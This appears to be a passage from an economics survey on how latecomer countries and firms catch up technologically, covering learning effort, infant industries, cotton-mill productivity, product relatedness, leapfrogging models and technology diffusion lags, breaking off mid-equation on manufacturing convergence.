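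Even countries at the frontier need far more people to use technology than to invent it. In the United States, only about a tenth of people trained in science and engineering worked in research and development in the early 2000s, according to Gehl Sampath and Oyeyinka (2008), in *Technological Capability and Development*. They add that countries usually find it easy to move from craft workshops to modern factories but often fail at the next step, redesigning products and processes. This is an informed impression, since they don't count the successes and failures. If they are right, how fast a latecomer catches up at first is a poor guide to how fast it will catch up later.

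Firms need production experience to improve, but they also have to spend money on learning and organise it well. *The relevance of innovation studies* reports that many researchers found this when they went into factories. Their findings contradicted early theories of learning by doing, which treated improvement as automatic. In the simplest versions, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time a firm's total output to date doubles. At 20 per cent per doubling, a part that costs $100 at first costs $80 after one doubling and $64 after two, whatever the managers do. In practice, a crew that makes steel for ten years without recording why batches fail may simply get used to the failures. Dahlman and colleagues describe the effort that learning takes: monitoring the plant, trying new things, following developments abroad and adding to the staff's skills.

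### Hyundai and the use of crises

In *Crisis Construction and Organizational Learning* (1998), the Korean management scholar Linsu Kim studied Hyundai Motor, which made this effort deliberately and which he called the most dynamic carmaker in the developing world. Like Cohen and Levinthal, he treated prior knowledge and intensity of effort as separate requirements, and a firm can be strong in one and weak in the other. Experienced engineers may learn little if they have no reason to change anything, as may eager workers who cannot follow the drawings.

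Hyundai chose to stay independent rather than let a foreign company run its development. It advanced in phases. In each phase, it prepared to receive a foreign technology, acquired it, assimilated it and then improved it. To prepare, Hyundai gathered what Kim calls migratory knowledge, which can move readily from one firm to another. This increased the firm's prior knowledge before the difficult work began, so its engineers could ask better questions when the foreign technology arrived and had a better chance of noticing what the supplier had left out.

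Hyundai's managers deliberately created crises to raise the intensity of effort. Managers can do this by committing a firm to something its staff cannot yet do, with a deadline that would be costly to miss. The staff then have a definite gap to close and little time for routine work. If they know too little to close it, the project fails instead of speeding up their learning, so the method depends on preparing them first.

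The order in which a firm takes on tasks also matters, because each stage gives it something to build on in the next. Lall pointed out that assembling a car from a kit is easier than making engines and gears, which is easier than designing a new car. Assembling kits gives a carmaker a first working copy, but the kit supplier doesn't have to pass on the ability to design a successor.

Kim's account explains how one very successful firm learned, but one case is not enough to tell how much the crises contributed. Other carmakers may have imposed equally harsh deadlines and failed. Knowing that a firm succeeded also makes it easy to assume that its effort was intense. Hours of training, the number of engineers assigned to a project or the number of trial runs would be better measures of effort.

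### Why firms in some countries learn more

If learning takes money and effort, firms need a reason to invest in it. Lall's 1992 framework for whole countries combines capabilities, incentives and institutions. He took it from the OECD's explanation of growth in rich economies and applied it to developing ones.

A country's capabilities consist of its physical investment, its human capital and its firms' efforts to master technology. Lall argued that none of these is much use alone. A country can build factories without the skills to run them, or train engineers whom no firm asks to improve anything. Incentives, including economic growth, stability and above all competition, determine whether firms use their capabilities and add to them. Institutions set the rules and can also change people's skills, attitudes and expectations.

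Incentives affect what firms learn as well as how much. Lall compared similar industries in India and South Korea. Firms behind high trade barriers learned to make do with local materials and to adapt equipment to small plants. Firms that had to export learned to cut costs, raise quality and design products for foreign buyers. Indian engineers could therefore become very skilled without bringing their plants' costs any closer to world prices.

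Training shows why Lall thought markets would not always produce enough capability on their own. Suppose it costs a firm $1,000 to train a worker, who then earns it an extra $400 a year. The firm gains $1,000 if he stays for five years but loses $200 if a competitor hires him after two. Firms will train more people if workers rarely change jobs, but then their knowledge spreads more slowly to other firms. Lall concluded that governments had to intervene, carefully and selectively, for industry to succeed. His evidence comes from a few countries, and those that intervened well also tended to have capable officials and educated workers, so it is hard to tell how much the interventions themselves achieved.

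Figueiredo examined 46 firms and 29 supporting organisations, such as universities and training centres, in northern Brazil after the country opened its markets in the 1990s. Some of the firms had developed the ability to innovate, which he attributed to government policy, foreign competition, the firms' own efforts and the local support organisations, rather than to openness alone. His sample covers one region and includes no comparable firms that remained protected, so it cannot separate these influences.

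### How long an infant industry takes to grow up

A new industry in a latecomer country usually starts with higher costs than its foreign competitors. According to the infant-industry argument, a government should protect the industry, for example with a tariff, until it has learned enough to compete. How long this takes depends on the initial cost gap and on how much faster costs fall in the new industry than at the frontier.

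Suppose an industry's unit costs are 50 per cent above those at the frontier, and frontier costs fall by 2 per cent a year. If the industry's own costs fall by 5 per cent a year, it needs 13 years to catch up. If they fall by 3 per cent, it needs about 40 years, and if they fall by 2 per cent, it never catches up. In the 40-year case the industry improves every year, so its owners can point to progress whenever they ask for the tariff to continue.

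The time a firm needs to master a technology varies so much between technologies that Lall gave no standard number of years. He expected a firm to learn quickly if most of the knowledge is built into the machines, if workers need little formal training, if few different specialists have to cooperate, and if quality and maintenance standards are not too strict. A technology that meets none of these conditions may take a very long time to master, and if it also changes quickly, the firm has to keep learning indefinitely.

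A protective tariff gives a new industry time to learn, but it also removes some of the pressure to do so. Lall called competition a double-edged sword because it is probably the strongest inducement to improve, but it can destroy a newcomer that is still paying the costs of learning.

By Lall's criteria, cotton spinning should have been easy to learn, since most jobs were routine and the machines did much of the work. France had its first modern spinning mill by 1778, Russia by 1793 and Switzerland by 1794. By 1833, leading cotton manufacturers from Alsace could tour English factories and report seeing nothing particularly interesting. Yet in 1911 Britain still accounted for 81 per cent of the world's net exports of cotton yarn and cloth. According to Gregory Clark's *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?*, mills in the low-wage countries outside Asia still needed tariffs to hold their home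 markets, even though some of these industries were well over a hundred years old.

### The same machines with more people

Clark's explanation poses a problem for the capability accounts, because many of the mills had the same machines and even the same teachers. British firms supplied most of the textile machinery used outside North America, along with manuals that gave operating speeds. The first Indian mills followed British designs, even for the stones under the machines, and in 1895 British managers ran 27 of Bombay's 55 mills.

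Clark measured a worker's efficiency mainly by how many machines he or she tended. He converted spindles into looms based on how many workers each needed in Britain, so about 90 ring spindles (the newer type) counted as one loom. The growth rates in the table are for each industry's stock of machines.

| Region | Weekly wage, about 1910 | Loom-equivalents per worker | Industry growth per year, 1890–1910 |
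|---|---|---|---|
| New England | $8.80 | 2.97 | 1.6% |
| Southern United States | $6.50 | 2.65 | 9.4% |
| Britain | $5.00 | 2.04 | 0.9% |
| Germany | $3.80 | 1.28 | 3.1% |
| Russia | $2.40 | 1.10 | 4.2% |
| Japan | $0.80 | 0.53 | 9.6% |
| India | $0.78 | 0.50 | 5.1% |
| China | $0.54 | 0.48 | 10.0% |

German mills paid wages 24 per cent lower than British mills did, but each worker tended so few machines that labour cost 21 per cent more per machine. Only Asian mills paid wages low enough to give them a real advantage over British mills.

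Clark pointed out that using more workers where wages are low, as most economists would expect mills to do, saves money only if the mill gets something in return, such as more output from each machine. Around 1910, a loom produced about 6.1 yards of cloth an hour in England, 6.0 in Japan and 4.0 in China. He calculated that even if Chinese machines had produced 15 per cent more than British ones, this would have justified less than 15 per cent of the additional workers.

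Inexperience did not explain much either. Mills in the American South grew almost as fast as those in China and recruited families from hill farms who had never worked in a factory. Yet each southern worker tended more than five times as many machines as a Chinese worker. Clark used wages to estimate the value of experience. Women in southern mills with ten to twenty years' experience earned only 39 per cent more than those with one or two. If New England workers had 15 years' experience and Chinese workers 18 months, the difference would account for just 8 per cent of the gap between them.

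The workers were not inherently less able, either. In 1911 more than a quarter of the workers in the northern American mills were Polish, Portuguese, Greek or Italian, yet mills in their home countries needed three to six times as many people per machine. Clark concluded that something about the local environment limited how hard people worked. Visitors to Bombay in the 1920s reported that spinners had little to do but refused to take on more machines, and an attempt to make them do so led to a great strike in 1928. Clark did not think unions were the root cause, because similar disputes broke out at very different numbers of looms per weaver. Indian weavers resisted moving from one loom to two, while British weavers resisted moving from four to six.

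If Clark is right, catching up in cotton had little to do with know-how, and more training would not have helped much. His evidence is strong against inborn inefficiency but weaker against differences in how mills organised work. A Polish spinner who emigrated to New England changed her employer as well as her country. The wage-based estimate captures what a worker learns over a career, not how a mill gets better at assigning tasks. Clark considered this and asked why British managers in India could not have observed better methods and taught them. Organisation also does not easily explain the American South, unless its new mills quickly adopted New England's methods.

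### Who decided how many workers to use

*Unions, Wages and Labour Productivity* (Gupta, 2006) offers a possible answer to the question about British managers. The managers often shared no language with the workers in Bombay. Mills left hiring and discipline to jobbers, labour supervisors who recruited workers through their own rural connections. The managing agents who controlled the mills came mostly from trading families and had little technical training. A British spinning master could therefore bring his knowledge of machines to Bombay but have little say over how many people worked on them. In Lall's terms, a mill could have been competent in process engineering but weak in organising the work.

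Clark and Susan Wolcott had argued in 1998 that resistance by workers kept productivity low in Bombay. Gupta also tested this by comparing the number of workers per machine in mills across India in five years between 1889 and 1933. Bombay had fewer workers per machine than other regions in all five years, although the difference in 1889 was not statistically significant. If militancy had been the problem, Bombay should have had the most. She estimated that in 1929, after a decade of strikes, Bombay's labour was 48 per cent more efficient than labour outside Bombay and Ahmedabad, the other main textile city.

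Gupta thinks higher wages forced managers to stop wasting labour. In *Wages, unions, and labour productivity*, Gupta (2011) adds that surplus labour on farms kept Indian wages low, which allowed inefficient management to survive. Clark thought the causation ran the other way, with workers earning more because they did more. Gupta's results count against the argument about unions more than against Clark's original 1987 claim, which did not blame unions. They also compare Indian regions with one another, so they cannot show how much of the much larger gap with New England better management would have closed.

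Poor cotton is another possible reason for the extra workers. Indian mills mostly used short-fibred cotton, which broke more often. Gupta cites an estimate that a worker on Indian ring frames dealt with nine times as many breakages per 100 spindles as an American. van Nederveen Meerkerk and Dixit (2024), in *Human Beings Are Too Cheap in India*, quote a 1940 government report which found that most Bombay spinners who minded only one side of a frame could not have managed two, because the yarn was so coarse. The visitor Clark quotes saw no broken threads on two frames, but only watched for three minutes, which is very slight evidence about a normal working day. Poor cotton can explain some of the overstaffing, but not at an Indian mill Clark describes that used good Egyptian and American cotton. A worker there still tended fewer than a quarter of the spindles that an American would have.

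Van Nederveen Meerkerk and Dixit argue that the extra workers were part of a deliberate business strategy. Demand for cloth in India rose and fell with the harvest, and customers wanted many different kinds. Owners kept large numbers of casual workers they could hire or dismiss as orders changed, and divided the work into more than 300 occupations, compared with about 135 in Britain and 70 in the United States. This strategy meant low output per worker but kept the wage bill down. Tariffs also helped Indian producers, who supplied over 80 per cent of the domestic market for fabric by the Second World War. On this account, the mills had little reason to learn to run more machines with fewer people. But the evidence comes mainly from Bombay in the 1920s and 1930s, and it does not explain why German or Russian mills also needed so many workers in 1910.

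Some of Clark's critics have questioned whether Indian workers were able to do more, even if they had been willing. Gupta, in *Work and Efficiency in Cotton Mills*, suggests that poor food and living conditions may have left them physically unable to work harder. In a 1908 survey, male factory workers in India weighed 105 pounds on average, compared with about 132 for British artisans thirty years earlier. Clark had already argued that few jobs in a cotton mill required strength, and that employers could have fed their workers cheaply if doing so would have raised output. Japanese mills did feed their workers, and housed them in dormitories.

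Japan's record is also hard to explain by lasting cultural differences. In 1910 Japanese workers each tended hardly more machines than Indian workers did, but the number in Japan changed within a generation, and over the following decades wages and productivity both rose much faster there than in India. Wolcott and Clark attribute this to greater effort by Japanese workers, while Gupta thinks that rising wages elsewhere in the economy forced Japanese managers to use labour better.

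## How existing industries help or hinder new ones

A factory depends partly on people and firms outside its gates. A company that starts making pumps in a region with car-parts makers can hire machinists who are used to fine tolerances, buy castings of known quality from a foundry, and send doubtful samples to a laboratory that has the instruments to test them. In a region without such industries, it has to train the machinists itself, import its castings or put up with bad ones, and keep a large stock of spare parts. If its main lathe breaks down three times a year and each new part takes four weeks to arrive from abroad, the company loses 12 weeks of production a year, compared with six days if a local toolmaker can make each part in two days.

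Many of these services cover their costs only when several firms use them. If 20 firms share a testing laboratory that costs $1 million a year to run, each pays $50,000, but a pioneer with no one to share it has to pay the full amount or do without.

Customers can help too. A carmaker that returns a faulty batch of pumps and explains the fault tells the pump maker something it would otherwise learn only when pumps failed in use. Perez counts competent and demanding local clients among the things a firm needs to succeed with a new technology. She also describes how networks of parts suppliers, repair services, shops and consumer credit developed around early household appliances such as refrigerators and washing machines. Firms that later introduced food mixers and electric can openers could use those networks.

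Know-how also passes between neighbours. The English economist Alfred Marshall wrote in 1890 that where people in the same skilled trade live close together, its mysteries are "in the air", because others soon take up and improve one person's new idea. In *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (1993), Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon quote him to justify their assumption that experience spreads within a country but not across its borders.

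### Measuring how close two products are

Existing industries help a new one only if they have what it needs. A country that exports one kind of fruit has cold stores and plant-health inspectors that can serve other kinds, while an oil exporter's pipelines are useless for fresh fruit. Relatedness is the extent to which a new industry draws on the same skills, inputs and institutions as existing ones.

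Because nobody can list everything that each industry needs, Hidalgo, Klinger and colleagues (2007), in *The Product Space Conditions the Development of Nations*, used trade data to infer how closely products are related. They reasoned that if two products need similar things, the same countries will tend to export both. They counted a country as an effective exporter of a product if the product's share of the country's exports was larger than its share of world trade. The ratio of these two shares is the country's revealed comparative advantage (RCA) in that product. If pumps make up 2 per cent of world trade and 3 per cent of a country's exports, the country's RCA in pumps is 1.5.

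The proximity of products i and j is the smaller of two conditional probabilities:

φ_ij = min{P(i | j), P(j | i)}

Here P(i | j) is the probability that a country has an RCA above 1 in i, given that it has one in j. Suppose 40 countries have an RCA above 1 in shirts, 25 in zips, and 20 in both. Half of the shirt exporters also export zips, and 80 per cent of the zip exporters also export shirts. The proximity is the smaller figure, 0.5. Using the smaller figure prevents a rare product from looking close to everything. If only one country exported zips, the probability of exporting any of that country's other products, given that a country exports zips, would be 1.

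*Across Time and (Product) Space* (2025) restates proximity in terms of *ubiquity*, the number of effective exporters a product has. Proximity is the number of countries that export both products divided by the larger of the two ubiquities. In the example, it is 20/40.

Density measures how much of a new product's neighbourhood a country already occupies. For product j it is

ω_j = Σ x_i φ_ij / Σ φ_ij

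where x_i is 1 if the country is an effective exporter of product i and 0 if it is not. Take a new product with three neighbours, at proximities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A country that makes only the first has a density of 0.6, and a country that makes only the third has a density of 0.1. One that makes the second and third has 0.4.

Density is a share of total proximity, so it does not measure how close a country's existing products are to the new one. If the three proximities were 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, a country that made only the first product would still have a density of 0.6, although nothing it made was closely related to the new product. Checking the proximity of the nearest existing product as well is safer.

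### How much relatedness changes the odds

Hidalgo and colleagues calculated proximities for 775 products. For products in which a country had a revealed comparative advantage (RCA) below 0.5 in 1990, they checked whether its RCA had risen above 1 by 1995. The chance of this was almost nil when the country's nearest existing export had a proximity of 0.1 to the product, and about 15 per cent when the proximity was 0.8. For 79 per cent of products, average density was higher in the countries that made this transition than in those that did not.

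Even a country that already had a very closely related industry had an 85 per cent chance of not entering the new one within five years. If the chance of entry stayed at 15 per cent in each later five-year period, about half of these countries would have entered after 20 years.

Most products are far apart, and about 65 per cent of the pairs had a proximity below 0.2. Machinery, metal products and chemicals form a dense core. Most farm products and minerals lie at the edge, as do garments and textiles, which form their own clusters. Poor countries tend to export products at the edge, which have few close neighbours.

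Hidalgo and colleagues simulated how Chile and South Korea could diversify by letting each country move, in every round, into all products whose proximity to its existing ones exceeded a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.55, both reached the core, though Korea did so much faster. At 0.6, Korea filled the core after four rounds, while Chile spread very slowly. At 0.65, Chile could not enter any new products. The simulation assumes that every attempt succeeds and that a round has no fixed length in years, so it shows which products a country could reach but not how long that would take.

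*The Changing Global Division of Labor in Software* (2026) finds similar patterns in how cities begin to specialise in particular programming skills. On average, 15.6 per cent of possible entries happened. A one-standard-deviation increase in density (0.10) raised the chance of entry by about 5 percentage points. A city at the 90th percentile of density was about 12 points more likely to enter than one at the 10th. Software needs no ore and little heavy equipment, so the result suggests that people's skills alone can make activities related.

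Relatedness seems to matter more for complex products. *Economic Complexity Alignment and Sustainable Development* (2025) finds that greater product complexity lowers the odds of entry for countries with few related industries (low density) and raises them for countries with many. Countries with few related industries are therefore at a disadvantage in entering new products generally, and at a greater disadvantage when those products are complex.

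### Whether related industries cause entry

None of these figures proves that an existing industry helps to create the next one. Bananas and coffee both grow in the tropics, so a country that exports bananas may later export coffee because of its climate, without using anything it learned from bananas. Low wages, a good port or reliable courts could link other products in the same way. Hidalgo and colleagues explicitly took no position on what causes relatedness, which is reasonable for a forecast but unhelpful to a government choosing which industry to support. *Predicting the Emergence of the EV Industry* (2025), which applies the method to electric vehicles, links two products only if regions specialise in both more often than chance would explain. That test removes coincidental links, but not those caused by a shared climate.

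One way to look for shared conditions is to examine what similar countries export. *Scarce or Missed Opportunities?* (2026), a study of diversification in Latin America, makes two lists of 20 candidate products for each country and year, one ranked by density and the other by how common the products are among countries with a similar economic structure. On average, 48 per cent of the products appear on both lists.

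| Product appears on | Rate of later entry |
|---|---|
| Density list only | 24.6% |
| Similar countries' list only | 27.8% |
| Neither list | 11.8% |

The experience of similar countries therefore provides information that the density list lacks, as we would expect if shared conditions matter. But the two measures are strongly correlated across all products, so many products that appear only on the similar-countries list may have narrowly missed the density list. Similar countries may also have similar skills, in which case their exports partly measure relatedness too.

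The order in which countries start exporting products could also indicate whether one industry helps another. Proximity does not show this order, because it is symmetrical and researchers calculate it from the exports of a single period. *Productive Ecosystems and the Arrow of Development* (2018) contrasts this approach with a network built from records of how exports changed over time. Even a consistent order would not prove that the first product helped the second, since rising incomes could lead countries into both, one after the other.

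A country's RCA in a product can also change when its production of that product does not. Suppose oil makes up 80 of a country's 100 units of exports and pumps make up 0.9, while pumps are 2 per cent of world trade. Its RCA in pumps is 0.45. If oil revenue falls to 20, total exports fall to 40 and the RCA in pumps rises above 1.1. The country would then count as a new pump exporter even though it makes no more pumps than before.

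Better evidence comes from cases where outsiders decided which industry a place would get, as in China's 156 Projects. Suppliers and customers of the steel plants that received training gained, which supports a causal effect along the supply chain. But overspecialised host counties lost, which suggests that a big project can also leave the surrounding area with fewer other industries to build on.

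### Old equipment that fits together

An existing industry can also hinder its successor. In *Imperial Germany and the Industrial Revolution* (1915), Thorstein Veblen argued that Britain was at a disadvantage because it had industrialised first. Germany had borrowed British technology without having to keep Britain's ageing equipment. His best-known example was the small British coal wagon, which he called a "silly little bobtailed" carriage.

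Larger wagons would have carried more coal for each tonne of wagon. But tracks, sidings, terminals and unloading gear suited the small ones, so a railway that wanted the full benefit had to alter many of these along with the wagons. Because the parts wore out at different times, owners replaced old wagons with small ones that fitted the existing sidings, and repaired sidings to suit the small wagons still in use. Divided ownership made the change harder, because collieries and merchants owned many of the wagons while railway companies owned the track.

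Keeping old equipment can be sensible. Suppose an old railway system costs £70 a year to run, while a new one costs £50 to run plus £30 a year for the money invested in it. The owners of the old system are right to keep it, since £70 is less than £80. A latecomer would have to build either system from nothing. If the old type would cost it £95 a year, including the investment, it would choose the new one. At first the latecomer has the more modern railway, but the established owners spend less each year. They are at a real disadvantage if the new system improves until its full cost is below £70 and they still cannot agree to replace everything together.

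Historians disagree about whether Britain's small coal wagons were inefficient. Van Vleck, in *Delivering Coal by Road and Rail in Britain*, argued that critics had judged the wagons in isolation. She saw them as part of a wider coal distribution system, in which small loads gave flexibility and replaced more expensive forms of delivery. A reply, *The efficiency of Britain's silly little bobtailed coal wagons* (1999), took up Veblen's claim that rolling stock and infrastructure were so interdependent that they held back modernisation. Van Vleck's argument weakens Veblen's example more than the mechanism he proposed, because if the wagons also suited the coal merchants' yards, even more things would have had to change at once.

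### Entering while a technology is new

Carlota Perez and Luc Soete argued in 1988 that a latecomer's chances depend on the age of the technology. They divided its life into four phases, from the first innovation to maturity, and concluded that outsiders can enter most easily in the first and last phases, which they called windows of opportunity.

In a technology's last phase, manufacturers have standardised and automated production, so a newcomer can buy the equipment and run it with less-skilled workers. But the equipment is expensive, the market has stopped growing and little room for improvement remains. Perez concludes that a country cannot catch up by using mature technologies alone, though they are probably the best way to build basic industrial skills and infrastructure.

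In the first phase of a new technology, nobody has much experience, plants are relatively cheap, and much of the growth is still to come. A newcomer needs a lot of scientific knowledge, but early in a technological revolution much of it is available from universities. Experience with the previous technology may even be a handicap if the new one needs a different kind of management. By the middle phases, the leading firms and their suppliers have acquired experience that outsiders lack, and they adopt further improvements faster and faster.

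The easiest time to enter is also when nobody knows which technologies will succeed. Suppose that ten new technologies each cost $10 million to enter, and only one makes any money, earning $80 million. Backing the winner looks cheap in hindsight, but a country that backed all ten would have lost $20 million.

Early entrants still need suppliers, infrastructure and demanding customers. Perez suggests that a country could build these up with mature industries and then use them to enter a new one. Her theory is therefore more compatible with relatedness than it first appears, since a window of opportunity is of little use to a country that lacks them.

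### How a leader can rationally fall behind

Leading countries can also enter the first phase, and they have more scientists and more money. Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon built a model to explain why leading countries might still leave a new technology to a follower.

The model has two countries, Britain and America, with equal numbers of workers who are equally good at growing food. In manufacturing, output per worker with technology i is A_i(K), where K is the country's total past output with that technology. Productivity rises with K, but more and more slowly. Britain has long experience with technology 1, so it makes all the manufactures while America grows the food. If consumers spend a share μ of their income on manufactures, British wages are μ/(1 − μ) times American wages. If μ is two thirds, British wages are twice as high.

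Technology 2 then appears. It is better than technology 1 at any given level of experience, but nobody has yet used it. The follower adopts it and the leader does not if

(1 − μ)/μ < A_2(0)/A_1(K_1) < 1

The right-hand condition means that the new technology is at first less productive than the leader's well-practised old one. The left-hand condition means that it is not so much less productive that low wages fail to compensate. Suppose British workers produce 100 units with the old technology:

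| Producer and technology | Output per worker | Wage | Labour cost per 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, old | 100 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Britain, new | 60 | 2 | 3.33 |
| America, new | 60 | 1 | 1.67 |
| America, new, if output starts at 40 | 40 | 1 | 2.50 |

British firms lose money if they switch, while American firms can undercut them as long as output starts above 50. As the Americans gain experience, their productivity rises faster than Britain's and eventually passes it.

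British firms would not switch to the new technology even if they foresaw this. In the model, all firms in a country share what any of them learns, so each would prefer to let the others bear the early losses. A firm large enough to keep most of what it learned might accept those losses as an investment. Brezis and colleagues note that a well-informed government could also gain by subsidising the new technology, although it would have to identify the right technology while it still looked inferior.

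In the leapfrogging model, a poorer country can overtake the leader under four conditions. The wage gap must be large, the new technology must look unproductive to experienced producers, old experience must not help much with it, and it must have much greater potential. The historical example offered is the Netherlands, which led in shipping, banking and trade and left cotton spinning to the somewhat poorer English. The estimates cited put Dutch income per head about 50 per cent above Britain's in 1700 but below it by 1820. This fits the model, but many other things happened to both countries in those years. Fagerberg and Godinho (2003), in *Innovation and catching-up*, find that the United States and Germany later caught up with Britain by organising production in new ways rather than merely imitating it. That also fits the model.

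Brezis and Krugman (1993), in *Technology and the Life Cycle of Cities*, apply the same reasoning within a country to explain why new cities overtake old ones when a new technology makes the old centres' experience irrelevant. High rents in the old centres, as well as high wages, can then push the new industry elsewhere.

The model greatly overstates latecomers' chances by assuming that both countries start at the same productivity with the new technology. America can therefore reach a productivity of 60 without machinists, toolmakers or laboratories. In practice, a country without them might start at 40, and its low wages would not be enough to make up the difference, so related industry can decide whether a follower is able to use the new technology to catch up at all.

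### What Korean firms skipped

Researchers have tested these ideas mainly in South Korea. In *Technological regimes, catching-up and leapfrogging*, Lee and Lim (2001) compared several of the country's industries and distinguished three patterns of catch-up.

| Pattern | What the latecomer does | Korean industries |
|---|---|---|
| Path-following | Takes the leaders' steps in the same order | Consumer electronics, personal computers, machine tools |
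| Path-skipping | Leaves out some of the leaders' steps | Memory chips, cars |
| Path-creating | Takes a different route from the leaders | CDMA mobile phones |

When Hyundai developed its own engines, it went straight to electronic fuel injection without first mastering the carburettor. In mobile phones, Korean firms and a government institute worked with the American company Qualcomm on CDMA, a digital standard that few others had adopted.

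Lee and Lim attributed the differences to the industries' technological regimes, which include how predictable an industry's progress is and how easily a latecomer can get outside knowledge. In memory chips, each generation had a clear target, a larger capacity on a single chip, so a latecomer could skip ahead to a generation that the leaders had not yet finished. Machine tool makers improve their products through years of work with particular customers, and much of what they learn is tacit, so a newcomer cannot skip those years by buying the latest design.

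Path-creating entry can still depend on older industries. Lee, Lim and Song (2005), in *Emerging Digital Technology as a Window of Opportunity and Technological Leapfrogging*, studied how Korean firms caught up in digital television even though the nature of the technology put them at a disadvantage. The switch to digital reduced the value of the leaders' expertise in analogue circuits. The Korean firms skipped a generation of television technology, but they already made analogue sets and could still use their assembly lines, component suppliers and dealers.

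In later work, Keun Lee put more weight on technology cycle time, the average age of the patents that new patents in a field cite. A patent from 2000 that cites patents from 1998, 1996 and 1991 has lags of 2, 4 and 9 years, an average of 5. When cycles are short, new inventions rely little on old ones, so the leaders' knowledge soon loses its value. In fields with long cycles, a latecomer has to master decades of earlier work before it can compete. Lee therefore advised latecomers that already have some capability to specialise first in fields with short cycles, such as electronics, and move later into fields with long ones. *Economic catch up and technological leapfrogging* attributes much of South Korea's success to leading firms that entered new, fast-changing technologies.

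A short cycle can also hurt a beginner. A firm that needs six years to reach normal yield never reaches it if the technology changes every three, and may end up in the lockout that Cohen and Levinthal described. Predictable change is less dangerous, because the firm can prepare for the next generation while learning the current one.

The evidence also relies heavily on South Korea and Taiwan, which succeeded. Countries that entered the same fields and failed may have left few patents to count. In the late twentieth century, the fields with short cycles were largely electronics and computing, whose markets were growing very fast, so the effect of short cycles is hard to separate from that of market growth. Patents record invention, so they may miss much of a firm's progress while it is learning to make good products.

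### When existing industry speeds up borrowing

A large petrol-car industry would both help and hinder a country that borrows electric-car technology. Its brake makers, paint shops, crash-test laboratories and dealers could serve electric cars, but its engine plants could not, and few of its engineers would know how to make battery cells. An established carmaker has already paid for its engine plant, so it would compare only the running cost of that plant with the full cost of an electric line. A newcomer in the same city could hire the same people and use the same suppliers without an engine plant to protect. Existing industry may therefore be most useful to newcomers that borrow the technology.

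A newcomer to the old industrial city would still have to pay the city's wages. Existing industry lowers a location's labour costs only if it raises productivity by a larger proportion than it raises wages. If each worker in the city produces 80 units for a wage of 2, the labour for 100 units costs 2.5. A region with half the wages has lower labour costs if each worker there produces more than 40 units. Workers might produce 50 units each if the region has a few related industries, which would bring the cost down to 2.0, but only 30 if it has none, which would raise the cost to 3.3 and leave the old city cheaper.

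Local industry matters more once a new plant is running. A foreign contractor can bring its own fitters, spare parts and test equipment to get the plant working, but after the contractor leaves, the plant's yield depends on the local suppliers and repairers its managers can call when something breaks.

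## How fast followers have caught up, and which theory fits

The theories of catch-up make different forecasts in only a few cases, such as a plant with good engineers but no suppliers nearby. They all predict that a follower with skilled people and a large gap to close will grow quickly, so fast growth in such a country is not evidence for one theory over another. The table gives the forecasts for four kinds of follower, where "expertise" means knowledge related to the technology the follower borrows.

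| Follower | Gerschenkron; Nelson–Phelps rule | Logistic rule; Cohen and Levinthal | Lall; relatedness | Do they disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gap, strong expertise | Fast | Fast | Fast, given some factory experience | Hardly |
| Large gap, weak expertise | Fast, once a spurt begins | Slow, or falls further behind | Slow | Yes |
| Small gap, strong expertise | Little extra growth, short lag | Little extra growth, short lag | Little extra growth, short lag | No |
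| Strong expertise, no related industry | Fast if the gap is large | Fast if the gap is large | Quick first copy, slow to reach normal yield | Yes |

The theories' predictions differ most in the second row. If a follower has a tenth of the frontier's productivity and little expertise, it grows by 9 per cent a year under the Nelson–Phelps rule, even with φ at only 0.01. Under the logistic rule with c at 0.015, it grows by less than 1.4 per cent a year and falls further behind a frontier growing by 2 per cent. Gerschenkron would expect a bank or a ministry to make up for the missing expertise.

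In the last row, Gerschenkron would treat the missing neighbours as a reason to build the steelworks, the railway and the mine together. Cohen and Levinthal focused mainly on what a firm's own staff know. Lall and the relatedness researchers would expect the plant to start up and then lose weeks whenever something breaks. This row is the hardest to test because studies of relatedness measure whether a country enters an industry, not how fast it improves afterwards.

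### When technologies arrived, and how much people used them

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. The lag varied widely between countries and technologies, and newer technologies were adopted sooner after their invention.

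They inferred each lag from the shape of a country's adoption curve. Suppose one country has 1 telephone per 100 people in 1920, 4 in 1930 and 10 in 1940, and another reaches the same figures in 1950, 1960 and 1970. The second curve is the first one moved 30 years to the right, so the telephone arrived 30 years later in the second country.

An average lag of 45 years overstates how far followers were behind the leading country, because it is counted from the invention and the leader also took time to adopt. If the leader took 15 years, a country with a 45-year lag was 30 years behind it. The trend towards shorter lags may also be overstated, because a technology invented 20 years ago cannot yet show a 40-year lag. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, covers 31 technologies, including newer digital and energy ones, and finds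 an average lag of 41 years.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, measured how quickly gaps between countries in the use of a technology closed. For a typical technology the gap shrank by about 4 per cent a year, a rate that would halve it in 17 years. Convergence was three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for earlier ones. The same countries tended to be ahead in every technology, so something more general than knowledge of a particular field, such as income, schooling or institutions, probably matters too. Otherwise a country should be early with some technologies and late with others. But these figures measure only use, and a country can use telephones without knowing how to make them.

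Early arrival did not guarantee heavy use. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) separates arrival from use by also measuring how far a country's adoption curve lies below the common one. It covers 25 major technologies and 139 countries. Over two centuries, the adoption lags of poor countries moved closer to those of rich ones, but their intensity of use fell further behind. Comin and Mestieri estimate that differences in arrival account for a significant part of the divergence in incomes in the nineteenth century, and differences in use for the divergence in the twentieth. The World Intellectual Property Organization's paper puts intensity of use in developing economies at about 53 per cent of that in advanced ones.

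Gerschenkron's theory fits the first of these trends fairly well, since a backlog of existing technology can arrive quickly, but it doesn't explain why use fell behind. Lall's account could explain that, because a factory that runs badly gives people little reason to build another. Poverty could too, because people with low incomes buy less of most things, so low income may be a cause of low use as well as a result of it.

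### Whether factories in poor countries converge

Factory productivity is closer to what the theories are about. In *Unconditional Convergence in Manufacturing* (2013), the Harvard economist Dani Rodrik reported that manufacturing productivity grew faster in countries where it started lower. The convergence was unconditional, meaning it appeared without adjusting for schooling, policy or institutions. If this is right, factories in a country that is far behind and has weak expertise still catch up, as the Nelson–Phelps rule predicts. Rodrik thought poor economies as a whole failed to converge because they employed too few people in manufacturing.

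Economists test for this by estimating

growth of ln L = α + β ln L₀ + year effects

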